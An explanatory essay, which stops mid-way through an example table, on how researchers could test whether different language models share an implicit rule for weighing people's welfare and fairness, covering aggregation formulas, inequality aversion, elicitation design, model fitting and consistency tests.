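# Do different language models share a rule for weighing people's welfare and judging fairness?

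## Aggregation rules and what it means to share one

People now ask large language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text, to recommend one restaurant for a group, divide up goods or decide which patient goes first. When the people affected want different things, any answer sets one person's gain against another's loss. An aggregation rule turns the welfare of several people into one ranking of the options. Economists call this a "social welfare function". The oldest such rule, from Jeremy Bentham, adds up everyone's welfare. Its best-known rival, which economists took from John Rawls, ranks options only by the welfare of whoever is worst off. A model whose instructions contain no rule still has to choose, and the rule that best describes its choices is called its implicit rule. The term refers only to the model's behaviour, not to how it computes an answer.

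Models from different companies might well share an implicit rule, because the companies build them in much the same way. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then optimising it against preferences or rewards. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers fit a single reward score to these comparisons and train the model to score well.

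Fitting a single score to many people's preferences already aggregates them. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine a population in which one half ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them in reverse. The pooled comparisons are tied, so a single score cannot identify B as the compromise. Training may then settle on A or C, each the least-liked answer for half the population, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

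Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, inspect and retrain their parameters. Outsiders can study the rest only by asking them questions and reading the answers.

### The rules, and the scale that joins them

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, put the following case to three language models. Two people rate five options from 0 to 10. The first person gives option C a 1 and the second gives it a 9, while both give option D a 4. Written as pairs, C is (1, 9) and D is (4, 4). With u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the welfare of n people, and the ratings standing in for welfare, three standard rules come out like this:

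| Rule | Picks the option with the largest | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 10 | 8 | C |
| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 9 | 16 | D |
| Maximin | min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) | 1 | 4 | D |

Researchers on group recommendation call maximin "least misery", and Du's audit compares it only with the sum. The Nash product comes from John Nash's 1950 proposal that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Maximising the product favours a larger total but penalises leaving anyone with very little, which puts this rule somewhere between the other two.

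One formula makes "somewhere between" exact. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, use it in this form, leaving out a constant:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), and at α = 1, W = Σ log uᵢ

The sum runs over the people, and α, which is zero or more, measures inequality aversion. At α = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it adds logarithms, and since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, it ranks options exactly as the Nash product does. As α grows without limit it approaches maximin. To see why, take the value that W puts on one more unit of welfare for someone at level u, which is u^(−α). In option C one person is at 1 and the other at 9, so an extra unit for the first counts 9^α times as much as an extra unit for the second. That factor is 1 at α = 0, 3 at α = 0.5, 9 at α = 1 and 81 at α = 2. Before long nobody but the worst-off person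 matters. (A warning for anyone comparing papers: Zhong and colleagues write the same family with the exponent itself as α, so in their notation 1 is the sum and 0 is the Nash product.)

The formula's choice between C and D flips at α = 0.5, where W is proportional to the sum of square roots, which is 1 + 3 for C and 2 + 2 for D. The formula picks C when α is below 0.5 and D when it is above. So if a model picks D, we can conclude only that its α exceeds 0.5, if it has an α at all. The model could be using α = 0.6, the Nash product or maximin.

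Changing the alternative to C narrows things down. For any unequal outcome there is an equal one that W counts as exactly as good, which economists call the equally-distributed equivalent. For the pair (1, 9) it runs as follows:

| α | Equal outcome as good as (1, 9) |
|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | (5, 5) |
| 0.5 | (4, 4) |
| 1 (Nash product) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (1.8, 1.8) |
| towards infinity (maximin) | towards (1, 1) |

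A chooser who picks (4, 4) over C but C over (3, 3) therefore has an α between 0.5 and 1. Real models make mistakes and change their answers, so a usable estimate requires many choices.

The tie at α = 0.5 is very close to a human estimate. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point, depending on where that person starts on a scale from 0 to 10. With the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and the fitted α was 0.48. A planner with that α would narrowly choose C over D. If ratings of options behave like life satisfaction, which is far from certain, then the choice between C and D is also close by human standards, and neither answer from a model would seem unusual.

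### Fairness properties that are not points on the scale

Plenty of fairness judgements concern who holds what, and for those the welfare totals are too thin a description. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a lamp, a desk and a rug. Ann values them at 5, 4 and 1, Bob at 1, 4 and 5, and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Write vᵢ(S) for the value that person i puts on a share S. Four properties matter in what follows:

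- A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own: vᵢ(own share) ≥ vᵢ(any other share).
- It is proportional if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the value that they themselves put on the whole.
- It is equitable if it makes the values vᵢ(own share) as equal as possible.
- It is Pareto optimal if no other available division is better for someone and worse for nobody.

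The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* traces proportionality to Hugo Steinhaus in 1948, equitability to Dubins and Spanier in 1961, and envy-freeness to Duncan Foley in 1966.

In division X, Ann takes the lamp and the desk and Bob takes the rug, which gives welfare of (9, 5). Bob values Ann's share at 5, the same as his own, so X is envy-free. It is also proportional and Pareto optimal, but it leaves a welfare gap of 4. In division Y, Ann takes the lamp and the rug and Bob takes the desk, which gives (6, 4). The gap of 2 is the smallest possible with these goods, so Y is equitable. But both people are worse off than in X, and Bob receives less than half of what he thinks the goods are worth. He also envies Ann, whose share he values at 6.

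Every rule on the α scale ranks an outcome higher if it gives everybody more, so no value of α selects Y. A model that chooses Y because its numbers are closer together is using a criterion outside this family, but a program that fits α to the model's choices will still return a value.

Envy has even less to do with the scale. If X stays the same but Bob values the lamp at 3 instead of 1, the welfare pair is still (9, 5) and W is unchanged for every α. But Bob now values Ann's share at 7, so he envies her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes the general point that utility data alone cannot distinguish an envy-free allocation from one with envy, because that requires knowing what each person thinks of the other people's shares.

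For two people whose values add up like Ann's and Bob's, a division is envy-free exactly when it is proportional. With three or more, a division can be proportional without being envy-free. For example, one of three people can hold a full third by their own valuation and still prefer a neighbour's larger share. Neither term applies to Du's case, because C and D contain no shares. Pareto optimality does apply. The other three options were rated (0, 4), (4, 2) and (2, 2), and D is at least as good as each of them for both people, so the choice is between C and D.

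When two people want one indivisible object, no allocation of it is envy-free or proportional. Researchers therefore use weaker standards, such as allowing envy only if removing a single item from the envied share would eliminate it. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Subadditive Valuations* (2020) cites a proof that any division with the largest Nash product, the product of people's welfare levels, is Pareto optimal and meets this weaker standard. This makes it hard to infer a model's rule from its answers, because keeping envy low and maximizing the Nash product will often lead to the same division.

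### What every such rule assumes

All of these formulas treat one person's 4 as comparable with another's 4. How much comparison a rule needs becomes clear if one tampers with the ratings and watches the winner change:

| Ratings of C and D | Sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: (1, 9) and (4, 4) | C | D | D |
| First person rates out of 100: (10, 9) and (40, 4) | D | D | C |
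| First person adds 10 to every rating: (11, 9) and (14, 4) | C | C | C |
| Both people add 5 to every rating: (6, 14) and (9, 9) | C | C | D |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts the comparisons a rule can require into those of levels (is Ann better off than Bob?), units (is her gain bigger than his loss?) and zeros (is she above or below the zero point?). Maximin requires comparable levels. The sum requires comparable units but doesn't depend on where each person's zero lies. The Nash product depends on the zeros but not on each person's units, so a rating out of 100 does no harm. Zhong and colleagues note that, within the family, the sum is the only rule unaffected by individual zeros and the Nash product is the only one unaffected by individual scales.

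Values of α strictly between 0 and 1 are the most demanding, since they require both a common unit and a true zero. If both people add 5 to every rating, the tie between C and D moves from α = 0.5 to about 1.2. A choice of D then implies a different bound on α, even though the outcomes, and perhaps the two people's feelings about them, are unchanged. Two models' α values are therefore comparable only if both models saw the same scale with the same zero. The formula also breaks down for α of 1 or more when someone's welfare is zero or negative, because the logarithm and the negative powers have no finite value at zero. Nash's remedy was to measure each person's welfare from what they would get without a deal.

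Such comparisons are harder to defend if welfare is a private feeling than if it is an objective condition such as health. Du states that the audit assumes the rating scale is comparable. Layard and Oparina make the same assumption about life satisfaction, arguing that answers could hardly track people's circumstances so well if everyone used the scale in their own way.

The formulas above count each person equally, since swapping two people's welfare levels leaves W unchanged. This is a separate assumption that comparability does not require. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, stress that a planner chooses the weights and that equal weights are a value judgement like any other.

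A model that simply adds up welfare can look egalitarian if it gives its user extra weight. In Du's presentation of the case, the first person is "You", the user who is talking to the model. If that person's welfare has weight w and the other person's has weight 1, C scores w + 9 and D scores 4w + 4, so D wins when w exceeds 5/3. A model that counts its user twice as much as the other person will therefore pick D, as an egalitarian model would. Only cases in which the user gains from the unequal option can show whether a model is egalitarian or just favors its user.

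### Four claims behind "the models share a rule"

The weakest claim is that the models make the same choices. To test it, researchers must give the models identical cases, with no rule in the instructions, and compare the answers case by case. Overall percentages are not enough, because two models that each choose the option with the largest sum half of the time may never agree on a single case. The cases must also be ones where the rules give different answers, since every sensible rule picks an option that everybody likes best. And because models sometimes change their answer when someone repeats the question, agreement between two models means little without each model's self-agreement, which is how often it gives the same answer to the same question. When Du left the method to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. If all three had recommended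 D, they would have shared a choice and a lower bound on α, but one could still have been using an α of 0.6 and another maximin.

A stronger claim is that the models have the same fitted α. Showing this requires a separate estimate for each model, from its own choices on the same task, with margins of error small enough for agreement to be informative, since estimates with wide margins can overlap even when the models differ. The fitting method also must not push the estimates toward each other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) meets this last condition for two related weights, one on altruism and one on inequality, which it estimates separately for every model and persona. These weights differ from α because they describe a chooser who receives one of the payoffs (a participant role), while α describes a planner with no stake in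 the result.

In human surveys, the estimate of α depends heavily on the question. According to Layard and Oparina, studies of income inequality usually find an α between 0.1 and 0.5 when respondents judge a transfer from a richer to a poorer person, and between 1 and over 3 when they choose between whole societies. In their own survey, respondents who said that the questions made no sense to them had an α of about −0.1, while those who understood the questions well had an α above 0.6. A confused respondent can therefore look like a utilitarian, whose α is zero. Two models with an α near zero may share a principle, or both may have misunderstood the questions, so researchers need to check comprehension before concluding that the models share values.

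Models can also lean in the same direction without having the same fitted values. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks in a simulated community and concluded that most of them favour group productivity even though severe inequality results. The models' fairness scores still ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. These scores measure how the tasks were distributed and don't estimate any model's α.

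Models could instead share a ranking of fairness properties, for instance by putting freedom from envy above equal welfare. Ratings such as (1, 9) and (4, 4) don't show how a model ranks these properties. Testing this requires divisions like X and Y, built so that the two properties in each pair favor different divisions, with information on how much each person values every share. Two models with the same α may choose differently here, because envy can appear or disappear while W stays the same.

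The strongest claim is that the models run the same internal computation, which matching answers can't establish, however many there are. One model might compare the lowest ratings and another might reject any option that someone rates below 2, and both would choose D. Du says that a match between a choice and a rule's output does not show that the model represented or followed the rule. Being able to apply a rule doesn't show this either, since all three models in the audit could apply either rule when told to.

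To show that two models share a rule, a researcher would need evidence from inside the models. For example, they would have to find a quantity in one model that tracks the lowest welfare rating, alter it, and see the recommendation change as maximin predicts, then find the same arrangement in the second model. This requires open weights or a developer's cooperation. Even if the models did share a rule, they might not make the same choices. When a case is described in words, each model first has to judge how well off each person would be, and two models that apply the same rule to different estimates could recommend different things.

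## Eliciting judgements and fitting a rule to them

A single answer reveals very little about a model's implicit rule, so researchers collect many answers under controlled conditions and look for the rule that best reproduces them. They first build cases for which the candidate rules imply different judgements. Then they decide what role the model plays, what the numbers in each case measure, and what form its answer must take. Next they check that the model can apply each rule when told to, and they ask it about every case several times in different words. They fit the rule last, because fitting can't correct mistakes made in the earlier steps.

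### Cases on which the rules disagree

Dividing a fixed total between two people is the most familiar exercise but one of the least useful. With ten points of welfare to share, (5, 5) and (1, 9) have the same utilitarian sum, and every α above zero favours (5, 5), whether it is 0.01 or 100. Picking the even split therefore shows at most that a model dislikes inequality, not how much total welfare it would give up to avoid it. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) describes a similar problem in experiments where people divide money with a stranger. When the total is fixed, giving the stranger more also narrows the gap, so the experimenter can't tell generosity from dislike of inequality.

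In a useful case, the more equal option has a lower total. Choosing (4, 4) over (1, 9), for example, gives up two points of total welfare. Random draws rarely produce such cases. Stanley and colleagues drew all payoffs from the numbers 1 to 5, which allows 625 two-option cases. That grid suited their purpose, which was to measure how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. It would be inefficient for studying a planner, because the sum and maximin strictly favour different options in only 20 of the 625 cases, such as (1, 5) against (2, 2).

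Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differ in expected return and risk. From the 14,365 possible pairs of 170 investments, they set aside those in which one investment is better on both counts. For the open-weight models, they then used an algorithm to select the 680 remaining pairs that together give the most precise estimate of a model's attitude to risk. An algorithm could select welfare cases in the same way, by looking for pairs that tie at different values of α across the range that matters. Pairs in which one option is better for everyone, such as (4, 4) against (3, 3), are still worth asking about separately, to check that the model is reading the numbers. All twelve models passed the equivalent check on investments.

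### The role, the unit and the form of the answer

If a case concerns "you and another person", self-interest affects the answer, and a model that keeps more for itself may look tolerant of inequality. A planner case avoids this by giving the model no share in the outcome. Swapping who gets the larger number, (1, 9) in one version and (9, 1) in the other, also helps, because a model that favours one of the two people will then change its answer.

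The unit matters at least as much. Suppose the pairs are yearly incomes in some currency, and a model picks (4, 4) over (1, 9). It may be adding up welfare like a strict utilitarian while assuming that extra money does less for a person who already has a lot. If welfare is the square root of income, the totals are 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, an exact tie. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, which flattens faster, the utilitarian takes (4, 4). More generally, if welfare equals money to the power 1 − ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, a planner with inequality aversion α will treat money as if its inequality aversion were

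α + ρ − αρ.

If ρ = 0.5, a utilitarian (α = 0) appears to have an α of 0.5, and a planner with an α of 0.5 appears to have one of 0.75. Choices about money reveal only this combined figure, so separating α from ρ requires outside evidence on ρ or cases in which welfare is given directly.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, divide payments between itself and another person. Converted to the notation used here, their estimate of its inequality aversion is 0.48, the same figure that Layard and Oparina found for British adults. This match is no evidence that the model and British adults share a rule, because the British figure concerns life satisfaction among strangers, while GPT's concerns payments of which it nominally received a share.

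Two people may also value the same item differently, so a case about goods has to state both values or leave the model to guess. Stating welfare directly ("Ann's life satisfaction would be 4 out of 10") removes the guesswork if the model reads the scale as intended. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tied the scale to short descriptions of five people's work, relationships and fitness. British participants gave these lives median ratings of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Some rated the lives before choosing between them and others afterwards, with no systematic difference in the results. A researcher could likewise have a model rate the lives in one conversation and choose between them in another, then fit a rule using the model's own ratings. The researcher would then be less likely to mistake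 a difference in how well off two models think people are for a difference in their rules.

The veil of ignorance is a popular way to get impartial judgements. The chooser doesn't know which of the people they will be, so (1, 9) becomes an even chance of living at 1 or at 9. A person who would add up welfare when deciding for others might still prefer a guaranteed 4 for themselves because they dislike the gamble. Their choice would then reflect risk aversion, and a researcher who read it as inequality aversion would get α wrong.

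Cooper and colleagues measured aversion to risk and aversion to inequality in the same 297 people. In a medical setting, participants chose between a guaranteed life and a gamble on a better or worse one. In a policy setting, they chose whether to give everyone the same life or to make some people better off and others worse off. When gambles involving death were excluded, the median participant weighted a loss 2.2 times as heavily as an equal gain in the medical setting and 4.0 times as heavily in the policy setting. The two aversions were correlated (r = 0.62), but 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk.

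The difference is large in practice. Average life satisfaction in the United Kingdom was 7.45. Using participants' median answers about risk, Cooper and colleagues calculated that the actual spread of life satisfaction was as good as everyone being at 6.80. Using the median answers about inequality, the figure was 5.69. Both figures depend on how people handle very small probabilities, since some gambles had odds of one in a million. When the researchers allowed for people's tendency to overweight such odds, the reductions from the average shrank from between 0.46 and 1.76 points to between 0.30 and 0.74. The study also does not fully separate risk from inequality, because participants answering the policy question were told that they would be affected too, but not how. A planner case for a model can avoid this by stating who gets what and leaving out chance. Buchanan and Foster's finding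 that all twelve of their models are risk-averse about investments is not evidence of how those models treat inequality.

A forced choice between two options is the easiest form of answer to fit a rule to. Picking a division is a different task from proposing one, so results from one may not carry over to the other. Buchanan and Foster simplified the answer most, allowing only a single letter with no reasoning first. They liken such answers to fast, intuitive human judgement, so a model that reasons at length before recommending something may behave differently.

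### Checking that the model can apply each rule

If a model can't apply maximin when told to, its failure to choose the maximin option without that instruction is no evidence about its values. To check whether a model can apply a rule, the researcher presents the same cases with the rule spelled out and counts how often the model picks the option that the rule selects. The three models Du tested passed this check for the sum and for maximin.

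Rules that balance several considerations may be harder to follow. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* gave three open-weight models 23 profiles describing in words what to care about: their own payoff, a partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. The researchers then estimated from the models' choices in games how much weight each consideration had actually received. The models followed extreme instructions closely. Where a profile put all the weight on narrowing the gap, with a target of 1, the average estimate was 0.98, and where it put all the weight on widening the gap, with a target of −1, the average was −0.99. The models distinguished moderate instructions poorly. Profiles that assigned money a weight of one third and profiles that assigned it one half led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Those averages pool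 profiles that differ in other ways, which may explain some of the similarity. Still, a model that follows maximin perfectly may be unable to act differently on an α of 1 than on an α of 1.5, and a researcher should check this before treating a small difference between two models as meaningful.

The check also has to use the same wording as the cases. Chen and colleagues asked GPT three questions about their instructions, 25 times each, and it always answered correctly. But its choices became erratic when they reworded the prices.

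### Repeating and rewording each case

Models often favour an option because of its label or place in the list. Buchanan and Foster measured this bias by offering two identical investments labelled A and B. A model without the bias would choose each half the time and score 1, and one that always chose the same label would score 0. Nine of their twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they put at least 95% of the probability on one label. The bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it matters a great deal when different options are nearly tied, because a small push then decides the answer and the ties are used to locate α.

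The remedy is to ask each question twice, swapping the labels the second time. Suppose a model picks A 95% of the time when A is (4, 4) and 73% of the time when A is (1, 9). The log-odds of A, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by B's, are then about 3 and 1. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference, which cancels out the model's bias towards A. Here that gives log-odds of 1 in favour of (4, 4), which corresponds to choosing it 73% of the time. Averaging the two rates at which the model chose (4, 4), 95% and 27%, would give 61% and understate its preference.

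A model's choice between two options can also depend on which other options are listed. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others shifted the odds between those two in every model, though it should have left them unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12. Three of the five options in Du's case were never plausible choices, so the question is worth repeating with only (1, 9) and (4, 4).

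How many times to repeat a question depends on the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. At a temperature of zero, a model tends to give the same answer every time, so a hundred repetitions reveal little more than one, and variation has to come from changing the wording, names and order. At higher temperatures, repetition measures how consistent the model's preference is. For each game, *Jointly Modeling* ran 100 scenarios ten times each to measure consistency and another 400 once each to cover more ground. It started a new conversation for each run so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

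### From answers to a value of α

Take three cases that set (4, 4) against (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 6). The ties lie at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. A model that followed the formula without error would answer as follows:

| α | (4, 4) or (1, 9)? | (4, 4) or (2, 8)? | (4, 4) or (3, 6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (1, 9) | (2, 8) | (3, 6) |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | (4, 4) | (2, 8) | (3, 6) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (3, 6) |
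| Above 2 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

If the model chooses (4, 4), (2, 8) and (3, 6), its α lies between 0.5 and 1. A choice between (1, 9) and (3.5, 3.5) can narrow that range. These two options tie near α = 0.74, so the model's choice shows whether its α is in the upper or lower half.

Now suppose the answers are (1, 9), (2, 8) and (4, 4). Choosing (1, 9) requires an α below 0.5, and refusing (3, 6) requires one above 2, so no α fits both choices. The model may still be following a definite rule outside the family, such as accepting inequality only when the total rises by at least two points.

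Answers that fit some value of α can still come from a different rule. A model that rejects any option leaving someone below 2 would give the first set of answers, (4, 4), (2, 8) and (3, 6), and so appear to have an α between 0.5 and 1. A researcher can test for this by offering a choice between (1, 10) and (3, 3). A model with any α up to 1 would choose (1, 10), while a model with a floor at 2 would choose (3, 3).

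Three cases are too few to test whether a model follows the rule. Four of the eight possible sets of answers fit some value of α, so a model that answered at random would pass half the time. With ten cases that each tie at a different value of α, only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets fit, and random answers would pass about 1% of the time.

### Allowing for inconsistent answers

Real models waver, so the fit has to predict how often a model chooses each option. A common assumption is that the probability follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when two options are equally good. Write E for an option's equally-distributed equivalent at the model's α. Then

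P(unequal option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [E(unequal) − E(equal)])).

The precision λ measures how closely the model's choices follow the rule. When λ = 0 the model picks at random, and when λ is large it almost always picks the option the rule ranks higher. The difference between options is measured in E because E is in points of welfare whatever α is. The units of the raw score W change with α, so values of λ fitted to W would not be comparable between models with different values of α.

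At α = 1, the option (1, 9) is worth 3, one point less than (4, 4). With a precision of 1 the model chooses it about 27% of the time, and with a precision of 0.1 about 48% of the time. Anyone who compared the two rates alone would conclude that the first model cares about equality and the second hardly does, though both follow the same rule. Conversely, two different rules can produce the same rate:

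| Model | Chooses (1, 9) | Chooses (2, 8) | Chooses (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, λ = 1 | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| α = 1, λ = 0.1 | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| α = 2, λ = 0.45 | 27% | 41% | 50% |

The first and third models are indistinguishable on (1, 9) but differ on the other cases. The case at which a model's choices cross 50% identifies α, and how quickly they move away from 50% indicates λ. To fit both at once, a researcher multiplies together the probabilities that each candidate pair of values gives to the observed answers, and keeps the pair with the largest product.

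When precision is low, this takes many answers. With 100 independent answers to a case, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so even 41% is hard to distinguish from 50%. The unrounded rate for (1, 9) in the second row is 47.5%, and distinguishing it from 50% at two standard errors takes about 1,600 answers.

Evidence from actual models suggests that precision varies more than preference does. In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, the log-odds of choosing one option depend on the differences in return and risk between the two options. The ratio of the two coefficients gives the model's risk aversion, and the coefficient on return gives its precision. For open-weight models, they read the log-odds from the scores the model assigns to the letters A and B. For commercial models, they estimated the log-odds from repeated answers. Across the twelve models, risk aversion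 varied by a factor of nearly four and precision by a factor of almost forty. Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B had practically the same risk aversion, but the larger model was twice as precise. Buchanan and Foster also retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two risk attitudes fixed in advance, and its choices then matched the targets closely. Retraining a model towards a chosen α in the same way would be a good test of any procedure for fitting welfare rules, because the right answer would be known.

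### Testing whether any rule could fit

Fitting a formula to a model's choices gives a number even if those choices follow no rule. Revealed-preference theory, the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices, offers a test of consistency that doesn't depend on a particular formula. A chooser gets 100 points per round to spend on payments to two people, at prices that change between rounds. Picking one division when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if the choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that division X is at least as good as division Y, the chooser must never pick Y in a round where X would have cost less. Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

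Here is a violation in two rounds:

| Round | Price per unit for Ann | Price per unit for Bob | Chosen (Ann, Bob) | Cost of the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (20, 40) | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (40, 20) | 80 |

In both rounds the chooser spends all 100 points and gives less to the person who takes fewer points to help. Each division would have used only 80 points in the round where the chooser picked the other, so the choices imply that each is better than the other. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In this example they disappear at 80 points, so the CCEI is 0.80. A score of 1 means that there were no contradictions to remove.

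Chen and colleagues applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, with 100 runs of 25 rounds each. When the model divided payments between itself and another person, 81 runs had no GARP violations and the average CCEI was 0.997, against 0.967 for American participants. The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. When the researchers changed the price information from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", keeping the budgets the same, the average fell to 0.698 and 88% of runs scored below 0.9. The average was 0.871 when the model chose from eleven listed divisions instead of choosing freely. People's scores also fell when the presentation changed, but by less. Chen and colleagues declined to estimate preferences from either of these conditions because they could not establish that the answers reflected any stable preference.

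GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the limits of the test still apply. A chooser who gives everything to Ann obeys GARP, and so does one who spends 50 points on each person whatever the prices. The even split maximises the product of the two payments, so a rule fitted to those choices would have α = 1. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT drifts towards even splits in unfamiliar tasks because "50-50" is such a common phrase in its training text. A confused model might therefore appear to follow Nash's rule of maximising the product, whereas confusion made some of Layard and Oparina's respondents look like utilitarians.

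### Whether preferences hold when a case changes

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models have coherent values and that coherence increases with scale. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by turning each of a set of outcomes from that study into a ladder of seven versions, which differ in small steps on the one property that makes the outcome worth choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and an audit with GPT-5.5 as judge left 100. The researchers then had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never be less likely to choose a better version than a worse one over the same fixed outcome.

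Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the ladder and outcome combinations. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so ignorance of the right order doesn't explain the failures. The models recognised that one version was better than another and still chose it less often against a third outcome.

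Larger models were not always more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, the larger Mini 54.1% and the full GPT-5.4 41.3%. Letting the models reason first raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning did not help every model, however, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with it on. Average scores without reasoning also varied by subject, from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species.

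The measure is strict because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues found that the choices mostly did rise along the ladders, well enough that a version's position helped predict answers they had held back. The measure is also lenient, because a model that ignores the ladder and always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, since its choice rate never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its lead may be partly due to the test, because its choice rates were notably flat, it had the smallest share of statistically significant upward trends, and it had written the ladders.

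None of these ladders involved dividing welfare, but one that does is easy to build by comparing (4, 4) with (1, 9), (2, 9) and (3, 9) in turn. Whatever the value of α, the model should choose the unequal option at least as often at each step as at the one before, because one person gains and nobody loses. If a model often violates this pattern, its estimated α is not worth reporting, even if the estimate looks neat.

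### Estimating preferences and errors together

The logistic formula treats every departure from the rule as the same kind of noise, but tasks with several rounds allow other explanations. A model that contributes little to a common fund may give no weight to its partner's welfare, or it may fail to look ahead to the later benefits. In October 2026, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* presented a method that estimates preferences and such errors at the same time.

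Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three games lasting one to five rounds. In one they could contribute to a public good, in another they could contribute to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The prompt disclosed the partner's strategy, so that wrong guesses about the partner would not distort the results. The method assumes that a model values an outcome at

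m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + e × environmental benefit,

where m, the size of q, and e add up to 1. The restriction is necessary because doubling all the weights and halving the precision would predict exactly the same choices. Alongside the weights, the method estimates the precision, how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. The last of these matters even in a one-off choice. If a model picks at random 10% of the time, it will choose even a terrible option out of two 5% of the time, and a fit without this term would mistake those slips for low precision or a different preference.

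The inequality weight q is related to α but isn't a version of it. For two people whose payoffs count equally (a = 0.5) and no environmental effects, q = 0 gives the utilitarian sum and q = 1/3 gives maximin. Above 1/3, making the better-off person worse off raises the score even if nobody gains, which doesn't happen at any α. The two formulas also differ between the sum and maximin. In the earlier cases, (2, 8) and (3, 6) both tie with (4, 4) at q = 1/7. A model that consistently rejects (1, 9) and (2, 8) but accepts (3, 6) therefore fits an α between 1 and 2 but no value of q, so whether a model seems to have a rule can depend on which formula the researcher picks.

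The joint method predicted choices in new scenarios better than the instructed preferences did, even when the researchers re-estimated the errors around those preferences. It also predicted better than a method that estimated preferences but assumed nearly flawless choices. Weights and errors fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the instructed preferences did when perfect play was assumed.

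Standard questionnaires did worse. The researchers gave the same models 15 sets of one-off choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the partner's payoffs about equally and put almost no weight on the gap between them. When only money is at stake, this weighting is close to the utilitarian sum. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff fell to nearly zero. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaire results predicted.

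An implicit rule fitted to one-off choices may therefore not describe the same model once its own payoff depends on what others do. These results don't show whether a planner's judgements shift in the same way, because the models were participants in both the questionnaires and the games. The researchers also caution that their method can't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from errors, and that they used only one wording for each game and each profile.

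## Measuring agreement between models

Researchers can test whether several language models' answers to the same cases agree more than they would without a shared rule. This requires a null model, which describes how much agreement to expect without such a rule. It also requires measuring how much each language model agrees with itself, as a reference level, but most of the disputes below are about the null model.

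### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models judge the same 100 cases, each of which sets the option with the largest total welfare (the sum winner) against a more equal option. Each model picks the sum winner 80 times, and they give the same answer in 72 cases:

| | B picks the sum winner | B picks the equal option |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks the sum winner** | 66 | 14 |
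| **A picks the equal option** | 14 | 6 |

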